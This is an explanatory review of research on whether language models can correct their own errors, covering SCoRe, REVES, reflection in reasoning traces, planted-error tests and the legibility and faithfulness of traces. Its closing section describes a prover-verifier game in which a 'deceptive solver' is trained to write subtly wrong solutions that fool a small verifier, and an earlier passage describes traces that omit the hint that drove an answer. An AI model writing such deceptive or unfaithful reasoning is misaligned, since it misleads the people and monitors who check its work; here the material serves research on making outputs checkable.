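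Claude Opus 4.7 is the newest model with published counts. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, it reached 80% on a second pass without changing any right answers to wrong ones, while GPT-5.4 changed some. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6 right and 29 wrong answers on both passes. With so few items, a low rate of such changes could easily go unnoticed.

These studies can't show whether reward taught the models to correct themselves, because their developers' training methods differed in many ways. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a reward for correction.

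### Why imitating corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind studied whether reward can teach a model to correct its own mistakes. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of correction and tested it on 500 held-out MATH problems.

| Fine-tuning examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
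|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers paired with right ones | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the model's successful corrections, the first answer is always wrong. A model trained to imitate them sees no examples of keeping a right answer, which probably explains why it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples with two right answers largely fixed this, but it also made the model less likely to change any answer. In the last row, no answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The fine-tuned models often copied their first attempt word for word.

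The examples also contain the base model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changes which mistakes the model makes. During training on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the base model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, a model trained on paired programs repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3% before training. But its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs.

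Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own current errors. But simply rewarding the model for a correct second answer also fails. Kumar and colleagues found that both attempts became more accurate while the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. A model can earn full reward on the training questions either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and copying it, which requires no skill at finding errors.

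### A bonus for improvement

The team's method, SCoRe, uses two stages to discourage the model from copying its first answer. The first stage rewards only the second answer and heavily penalizes first attempts that differ from what the base model would have written. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first attempt, so it has to improve the second.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

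bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

With α = 10, which the team used, the rewards are as follows.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |

If training added the two rewards together, the model could get the highest total, 11 instead of 2, by getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. SCoRe prevents this by training each attempt only on its own reward, so fixing a wrong first answer doesn't increase the reward for the first attempt.

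The bonus favours fixing wrong answers less than the table suggests. The first attempt's reward is already fixed when the model writes its second, so subtracting it shifts the reward for every possible second attempt by the same amount. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first answer, the rewards are 1 and −10, so the difference is 11 in both cases. Averaged over many samples, the bonus therefore makes a right second answer count eleven times as much as it would without the bonus, and it discourages spoiling a right answer exactly as strongly as it encourages fixing a wrong one.

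### What the model learned

After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second, a gain of 4.4 points, whereas the base model lost 11.2 points between attempts. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from a drop in spoiled answers, from 15.8% of the 500 problems to 1.4% (79 to 7). The rest came from a rise in fixed answers, from 4.6% to 5.8% (23 to 29).

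This slightly understates how much the model improved at fixing mistakes, because after training it had fewer wrong first answers to fix. The share of wrong first answers it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%, which still left more than five out of six uncorrected.

The 15.6 points also make the method look more useful than it is, since anyone using the base model could avoid the 11-point loss by not asking for a second attempt. A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, which Kumar and colleagues also ran. That model scored 61.8% on its first attempt and 59.4% on its second, a loss of 2.4 points. Ordinary outcome reward therefore removed most of the base model's loss but did not teach it to gain from a second attempt. SCoRe's final score is 2.6 points above that model's first attempt, or 13 problems in 500, and requires two responses instead of one.

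Both stages seem to contribute. The gain between attempts was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage, and 2.6 without the bonus. Each difference from the full method is only about ten problems, so this is only modest evidence.

The results for code are more impressive. The team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python tasks and tested it on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, without showing it any test results. Training raised the share of programs fixed on the second attempt from 7.9% to 15.2% and lowered the share spoiled from 4.9% to 3.0%. Second attempts scored 64.6%, up from 56.7% for the base model, although first attempts were slightly less accurate. Here most of the gain did come from fixing mistakes. The base model spoiled few programs, so there was less to gain from caution. But the benchmark is small, and the increase in fixes is about 12 problems.

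SCoRe trained the model on only two attempts. When the model continued to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

### Later training for revision

Several later methods also reward revision but change what the model trains on. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a 2025 method called S²R trains checking and correcting separately, and its results also favour reinforcement learning over fine-tuning on examples. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces a chart. In the first stage, the model writes several revisions of the same first attempt and is trained only on the revisions, so it can't raise its reward by improving the first attempt. The second stage trains on both attempts together and can add a bonus for improvement, much like SCoRe's.

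*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses revision mainly to improve first attempts. Its base models were good at answering but poor at revising. The researchers trained them to rewrite an attempt after being told whether it was right, then to produce the improved answer directly. Between the two stages, the models often revised their own answers without being asked and wrote extremely long responses.

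*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a credit-assignment problem. If a model answers wrong, wrong and then right, ordinary training on the whole sequence rewards the two failures as much as the success. REVES instead turns each wrong answer into separate exercises. In one kind, the model sees the question and the wrong answer, is told that the answer is incorrect and tries to write a better one. In the other, it judges whether a proposed answer is right. Both use ordinary single-response reinforcement learning, and the team collects fresh mistakes in every round because the model stops making the old ones. Three rounds took about 30 hours, compared with over 48 for training on whole sequences.

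The next table compares REVES with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. In the fourth column, the model stops as soon as its answer matches the answer key. In the last column, the model's confidence determines when it stops and which answer it submits.

| Benchmark | Training | First attempt | Up to four attempts, answer key | Up to four attempts, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Ordinary | 17.9% | 21.4% | 18.7% |
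| AIME 2024 | REVES | 14.9% | 25.9% | 19.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Ordinary | 10.4% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| AIME 2025 | REVES | 9.3% | 22.3% | 15.1% |
| MATH500 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| MATH500 | REVES | 76.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |

With the answer key, REVES leads on all three benchmarks. Without the key, its lead shrinks to 0.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.6 on AIME 2025, and it does worse than the ordinary model on MATH500. The model has become better at producing a right answer after a wrong one, but it is still poor at telling which of its answers is right.

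When attempts are checked against an answer key, a model can succeed without correcting its mistakes. Liu and colleagues prove that two models with the same first-attempt accuracy can differ greatly after several attempts, and their proof uses the example of a model that guesses. If a question has ten possible answers, a model that repeats one guess succeeds 10% of the time however often it tries, while a model that makes a new random guess each time succeeds within four attempts 34% of the time. Some of the gain from REVES may therefore come from more varied answers, which raise pass@k for the same reason.

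A further experiment on AIME 2025 tested the revision and judging exercises separately and together. With only the revision exercises, accuracy rose from 7.9% on the first attempt to 16.5% with an answer key, but only to 8.3% when the model relied on its confidence. With both kinds of exercise, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 21.2% with the key and to 15.8% with confidence. The judging exercises alone did not help, so the model seems to need both skills. DeepSeek likewise rewarded its proof writer for judging its own work accurately.

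### When a test reports the failure

Running code can reveal whether it is wrong. REVES raised Qwen2.5-7B to 29.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, when the model had up to 32 attempts and received the results of failed public tests after each. The same model reached 23.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.5% after training on whole sequences of attempts. Qwen3-4B reached 50.9% with REVES, 41.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 49.5% with training on whole sequences. The advantage was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 54.0% against 53.2%. That model already wrote much longer responses and may have been catching some of its errors within a single trace.

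Outside feedback indicates whether the model should try again, and it may also explain what went wrong. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested these two functions separately on 378 short Python tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models that had no special training in revision. After each failure, the model tried again, up to eight times, with one of four prompts.

| Contents of the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
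|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Task, failed program and notice of failure | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Task, failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Before any retries, the three models solved 56.6%, 59.8% and 70.9% of the tasks. Retrying with test output improved considerably on those figures, but starting over did better for the two smaller models and about as well for the largest. Showing a model the details of a failure had no measurable benefit over telling it only that the program had failed. All four methods used the tests to decide when to stop, so the tests were valuable even when the model never read their output.

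Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. When the prompt included the failed program, the model wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started over. Across six model versions from two families, the harm was largest for those with the weakest first attempts. It was 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of the tasks and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Stronger models may therefore lose nothing from seeing the failed program, though all the models tested were small.

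Larger models also repeat their mistakes. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on writing trick questions for a psychology test. Software identified the questions that broke the rules, and the models explained what was wrong before replacing them. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the replacements that failed did so for the same kind of reason as the original. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. The rules were applied by AI judges, which agreed only moderately with human graders.

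A model also has to act on the feedback it gets. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models could use a tool to check whether the web links they cited worked. In GPT-5.1's final responses, 0.6% of the links were dead, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

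### Revise or start again?

Revising an answer uses tokens that could instead generate a fresh answer to the same question. Two fresh answers are of little use without a verifier, because if they disagree there is no majority. With three or more, a developer can take a majority vote, and revision has to beat that baseline.

Models that have only been prompted to revise their answers generally don't beat majority voting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several prompting methods with voting at the same number of generated tokens, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the 36 comparisons reliably favoured the prompting method, and ten favoured voting. At 7 billion parameters, repeated self-criticism and rewriting scored 3.6 points below voting on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on MATH-500. Counting only generated tokens understates the compute these methods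 use, since a model must also reread its earlier work to revise it.

One method, Reflexion, lets the model decide whether to retry. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried. Reflexion's score was respectable for the compute it used, but only because the method had become ordinary single-attempt answering.

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested a more efficient rule on seven models. The model revises a solution until a revision reproduces it word for word, then starts a new solution. The final answer is the most common one across solutions. With the same amount of compute on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method matched plain majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. But it was faster on a sample of MATH500 problems, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question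 compared with 176.5 for majority voting.

The revision method beat voting by 1.3 points on average where it fixed more answers than it spoiled by at least 0.25 percentage points, but lost to voting by 8.7 points where it spoiled more than it fixed. Training that stops a model from spoiling correct answers could therefore matter more here than the small number of extra fixes suggests.

The SCoRe results support this. With a budget of 32 responses per MATH problem, taking the most common of 32 fresh answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers, revising each once and then voting improved it by 10.5. REVES training also made revision more effective on code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.8% when an outside scorer chose among independent programs and 23.0% when the model revised one program repeatedly. After REVES training, the two methods were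 about even, at 29.3% and 29.5%.

SCoRe compared two ways of using 32 responses, both with the model trained to revise. The comparison leaves out a model trained on single attempts, which a developer who planned only to sample and vote would use. That model's first answers were 1.8 points more accurate than those of the model trained to revise, which could offset more than half of the 3.1-point advantage of revision.

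## Do the second thoughts in long traces fix errors?

Some second thoughts fix errors, but most only confirm an answer the model has already reached. When researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning, nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers. Reasoning models recover well from errors planted in their traces, but they are much worse at catching their own.

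In the revision experiments discussed so far, models made a second attempt when prompted. Reasoning models also reconsider unprompted within a single trace, a behaviour that DeepSeek's "aha moment" made famous.

### Does training create the habit?

Reinforcement learning makes reflection more frequent, but base models can already reflect without it. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model 500 questions from MATH, it wrote "Aha!" in one response and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in another.

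Such passages are hard to count because the words that signal them also have other uses. The team counted a reflection only when a keyword search and an AI judge agreed. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it gave too many false positives, although it is one of the ten words the DeepSeek team had counted. In one response, even "check again" was just part of a search procedure that increased k by one and repeated the check.

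Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They took questions on which it sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. That is close to what we would expect if reflection made no difference, but a model may also reflect more in attempts that are going badly, which could hide a benefit.

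The habits a model starts with can still determine how much it gains from training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter base models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

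The researchers looked for four habits in the traces: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. Traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, while traces filled with placeholder tokens left Llama's score at 30% to 35%. So neither the extra length nor the correct solutions explain the gain.

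Reinforcement learning then kept the habits that helped. In the model primed with all four, checking and backtracking became more common and the other two became less common. Qwen's checking also changed from written remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" to trying one combination after another without comment. A count of reflective words would have missed this later kind of checking.

Countdown suits these habits unusually well because its answers are easy to check, as are those of the logic puzzles that models revised successfully. The experiment also used fine-tuning to give Llama the habits it lacked, so it doesn't show that reward alone could have taught Llama to reflect.

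### What happens after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reflection changes an answer. The team collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of its marks in a sample. The team counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

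More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Depending on the model, text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they spent more of the trace reaching a first answer.

The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later fixed. The team's early-stopping test gives a rough idea of that share.

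In that test, a small model monitored Qwen3-8B's trace and ended the reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. In a less strict version, a second small model determined from the question, before the reasoning began, whether to allow up to three candidates.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Stopped at first candidate | Stopped at first or third | Tokens saved, first or third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
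| MATH500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 37.6% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 34.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 19.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 79.6% | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 21.7% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 24.5% |

When stopped at its first candidate answer, the model got 19.1% of answers wrong on average. Letting it continue reduced this to 15.3%, so reflection fixed about a fifth of the errors, net of any right answers it changed to wrong ones. This may slightly overstate the benefit, since the small model will sometimes have stopped the trace at a line that wasn't really an answer. The improvement would matter on an exam, but it takes many extra tokens, most of which go to problems the model has already solved.

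#### Better first answers

Models trained on reflective traces do better, which is surprising if reflection changes so few answers. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut long traces at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each resulting set of 28 million tokens. The models trained on traces with six candidates were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection for only 0.3.

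The researchers suspect that the extra passages expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem. If so, reflection would be useful for training even where it is wasteful when the model answers problems. But they had selected traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, so the traces contained little correction for the model to imitate.

A second experiment filled this gap. For each of 6,000 problems, the team had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer, and they varied the share of correcting traces from 0% to 100%. More of the correcting traces didn't help. At every share, the models followed a wrong candidate with a right one about 4% to 6% of the time, and accuracy barely changed. This agrees with the earlier finding that imitating corrections teaches models little about finding their own errors.

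Those models learned by imitation. To study reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues compared two openly available models with the versions they were trained from. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.3. These results suggest that outcome reward makes a model more likely to be right the first time but hardly improves its reflection afterwards.

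This evidence has a large gap because the method doesn't count corrections a model makes before it first states an answer. For example, a model adding 27 and 15 might write "7 and 5 make 13. No, 12", and then give the total as 42. The method would record a correct first try with no reflection. Some of the 7.7 points could come from such corrections.

### Why traces with a change of mind are less accurate

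d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the trace. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and examined over a million traces from checkpoints along the way. A trace counted as having a shift if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and an AI judge, GPT-4o, agreed that the model had then really revised its plan.

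Shifts appeared in only 6.31% of traces. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. This comparison pools three very different tasks, so the gap doesn't by itself show that changing course reduces accuracy.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
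| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. The model solved almost none of these puzzles, with or without a shift, but they supplied about 83% of the traces with shifts. They therefore lower the average accuracy of shifted traces far more than that of the rest. Without these puzzles, accuracy was 15% for shifted traces and 28% for the rest, but on crosswords alone the shifted traces did better.

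Mathematics has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model changes course more often on hard questions. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore compared traces on the same question and adjusted for how randomly the model chose its tokens. This shrank the gap from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, the same adjustment left a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A shift may be a sign that the attempt was already in trouble, so even an 8-point difference doesn't mean that the shifts did harm. Suppose a model attempts one problem ten times. Six attempts go smoothly and reach the right answer. In the other four, the model runs into a contradiction and changes course, and one of these attempts succeeds. Traces with a shift are then right 25% of the time and traces without one 100%, even though changing course gained a correct answer.

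The researchers also prompted models to reconsider by running each question again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 15.8% of its answers changing from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been less certain of its tokens. Qwen2.5-7B also improved, by 6 points on a smaller sample, but Llama-3.1-8B fell by 4.2 points. Because the researchers supplied the sentence, the gains don't show that a model would reconsider at the right times on its own.

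Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to modern reasoning models. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their mathematics traces had to fit within 750 tokens, which leaves little room for second thoughts. Training also improved them only slightly, with the smallest model's mathematics score rising from 31% to 35% and the Llama model's from 40% to 48%. Finally, the definition of a shift concerns changes of plan, and the instructions for the human annotators who checked the labels excluded small arithmetic fixes, which may be the most common kind of repair.

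The results for DeepSeek-R1, which the team tested as an outside comparison, are hard to use. The paper's text reports a shift rate of 0.25% or less on MATH-500, but the detailed results show about 5%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on traces without a shift was only about 54%. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 97% on the same benchmark in the early-stopping test, so the prompt or the scoring probably lowered DeepSeek-R1's score.

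### Planting an error in the trace

A better way to test whether a model can correct errors is to stop its trace, add a false step, and let it continue. Since the experimenter chooses where the error goes, the difficulty of the question can't explain the result.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this method on 14 models without reasoning training. Each model met the same error twice, once in the user's message and once as the beginning of its own response. The benchmark includes trivial slips, such as an answer of 3 to 1 + 1, along with faulty solutions to school and competition problems. Tsui defines the blind spot as

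blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. These models were able to fix many of the errors, but continued without correcting them when they appeared in the models' own text.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The next table shows accuracy after an error in the model's own response, averaged over the three sets of questions. For Qwen3, the first column shows the model with reasoning off, and the last shows the same model with reasoning on.

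| Model without reasoning, and its reasoning version | No reasoning | No reasoning, "Wait" added | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

This is the best evidence that words like "wait" can set off a correction that the model would otherwise not attempt. Reasoning models write these words without help, and Tsui traces this difference from other models to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no such words, while a typical one in two datasets of traces from reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of those traces cut its blind spot by 76%. A model can therefore learn the habit by imitation, although the traces it imitates came from reasoning models.

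Every item in the benchmark contains an error, however, so "Wait" could only help. In real use most first answers are right, and this benchmark doesn't measure the harm of doubting them. In the SCoRe experiments, changing right answers to wrong ones mattered more than fixing wrong answers.

#### Models that already reason

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models. They cut each trace at one of five points and made one of seven changes. Some were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others were noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or misleading, such as a false step or an invented mathematical fact. The model then continued eight times. In most settings nearly every problem still came out right in at least five of the eight, and the smallest model, with 1.5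 billion parameters, recovered least well.

An AI classifier labelled about 15% of sentences in untouched traces as expressing doubt. That share rose sharply just after text was inserted into a trace, most of all when the text was noise or a false claim, and returned to normal within about five sentences. But the models also doubted correct steps. After one such step, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and went on. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer.

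One change, paraphrasing, reduced doubt instead. Another model reworded the trace so far, keeping its content but not its hesitant style, and the reasoning model continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, and early paraphrasing made several models' traces about 60% shorter. This is the closest thing to an experiment that removes reflection, and it suggests that reflection helps. It isn't a clean test, because paraphrasing changes all the wording and not only the doubts.

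Adding "Wait" to make the models doubt their reasoning helped little where they could already recover without it. On logic problems, adding it after a false step raised the share of problems solved by less than 1 point, but adding it after the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning, inserted early in the trace, raised the share by over 20 points. Recovering from a false step also took more text. Eight of the nine models wrote traces 9% to 32% longer than the originals, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote nearly five times as much.

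#### Recovery without correction

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without noticing the error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in correct traces from Gemma-2-9B, which has no special reasoning training. They separated three outcomes: the model points out the error and fixes it, ignores it and gets the right answer anyway, or follows it to a wrong answer.

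| Questions | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On school arithmetic, the model almost never followed planted errors, but it almost never mentioned them either. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in the harder, multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the model followed 64.5% of the errors. Recovery from planted errors in easy problems is therefore a poor guide to recovery in harder ones.

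The first two columns are much less reliable than the third. The AI judge classed between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 cases agreed closely with each other and found fewer open corrections than the judge did. A study that uses an AI judge to count corrections may therefore count ordinary continuations as corrections.

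The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed fewer errors than Gemma. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for the difference, but DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and its base model is different from Gemma's. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of imitation.

### The model's own errors

A planted error is probably easier for a model to catch than one of its own, because it usually clashes with what the model would have written. The models could also already solve most of the problems in these tests. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had answered correctly, and Jia and Mu altered only traces that had reached the right answer.

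Tsui separately tested models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to fix at least that many. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, in which case reconsidering would not have helped.

Lack of knowledge may not be the only obstacle to fixing errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its trace was correct. Given one correct and one wrong trace, the classifier ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time. Yet when the models rated their own confidence out of 5, they gave wrong traces an average of 4.55 and correct ones 4.87. With DeepSeek-R1, the classifier ranked the correct trace higher 85% of the time.

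Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to repair the reasoning, including self-correction, and all four failed. One reason may be that the signal reflects how hard the question is as much as any particular mistake, so it can predict failure without identifying which line to change. The classifier was already right 79% of the time after the first step, when many traces would not yet have gone wrong.

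## Can a reader check an answer from the trace?

A reader can often check an answer from the trace, but rewarding only right answers can make traces harder to follow. Even a trace that is easy to follow may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers have trained a model to write solutions that people can check more easily, but it lost some accuracy. Findings differ on whether shortening traces makes them less faithful, mainly because studies measure faithfulness differently.

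"Checkable" can mean that a trace is valid (its steps are correct), legible (a reader can follow it) or faithful (it states what produced the answer). Suppose someone adds the remark "a professor thinks the answer is C" to a multiple-choice question. A model may switch from A to C because of the remark, then write an argument for C that never mentions it. Every step might be valid and easy to follow, but the trace isn't faithful. Another model might reach C through a mix of English, Chinese and unfinished equations. Its steps could be valid and could have led to the answer, but few people could check them. A trace can also be legible and faithful but not valid, if it clearly states a false step that the model relied on.

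Outcome reward tends to make valid steps more common, at least in mathematics. Legibility and faithfulness need tests of their own.

### Right answers that people can't follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding only right answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

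The team gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors did this reliably for solutions from before training, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader's check would be most useful. The time limit probably makes the effect larger than it would be for a reader with more time. The test also can't separate the effect of obscure writing from that of length, since a longer solution leaves less time for each line.

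The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero likewise did not discourage mixed-language traces, since an answer matcher ignores the language of the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language reward, the share of words in the target language, to the reward for a right answer. If 900 of the 1,000 words in a trace are in the target language, a right answer earns 1.9, compared with 1.5 if only half of them are. The language reward takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't measure whether the words make sense, and target-language words in random order would earn it in full. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the model on rewritten traces, so the finished model's more readable traces are not evidence that a language reward is enough to make reasoning legible.

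### An honest solver, a deceptive solver and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tried to restore legibility with a training game between a solver and a verifier. The verifier is a small language model that scores solutions, more like an AI judge than a rule-based program. In the main experiments, it was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the solver. The idea is that such a weak model can't easily work out the answer itself, so it has to depend on the written steps, and steps it can check should also be easier for people to check.

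One model plays both an honest solver and a deceptive solver, depending on its prompt. The honest solver tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the deceptive solver tries to get wrong ones accepted. If the game works perfectly, the honest solver's solutions are always correct and accepted, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution the deceptive solver can produce.

In each round, the team first collects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, sorted using the known answers, and trains a fresh copy of the verifier to score the right ones higher. They then train the solver against this verifier with reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems, giving it each role half the time. They add the solver's new solutions, including deceptive ones that fooled this verifier, to the training data for the next round's verifier.

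The solver's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. Here is how it works for a solution that scores 0.8 above average and one that scores below average.

| Role | Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Right | 0.8 above average | +0.8 |
| Honest | Wrong | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
| Deceptive | Wrong | 0.8 above average | +0.8 |
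| Deceptive | Right | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
| Either | Either | Below average | −1 |

An honest solver with a right but unconvincing solution gets −1, which is less than it would get for a convincing wrong one. The team found that this worked better than a reward that put correctness first. Under the correctness-first reward, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two solvers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

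With the reward in the table, the deceptive solver needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws, such as translating one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. Contractors judged the honest solver's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often.

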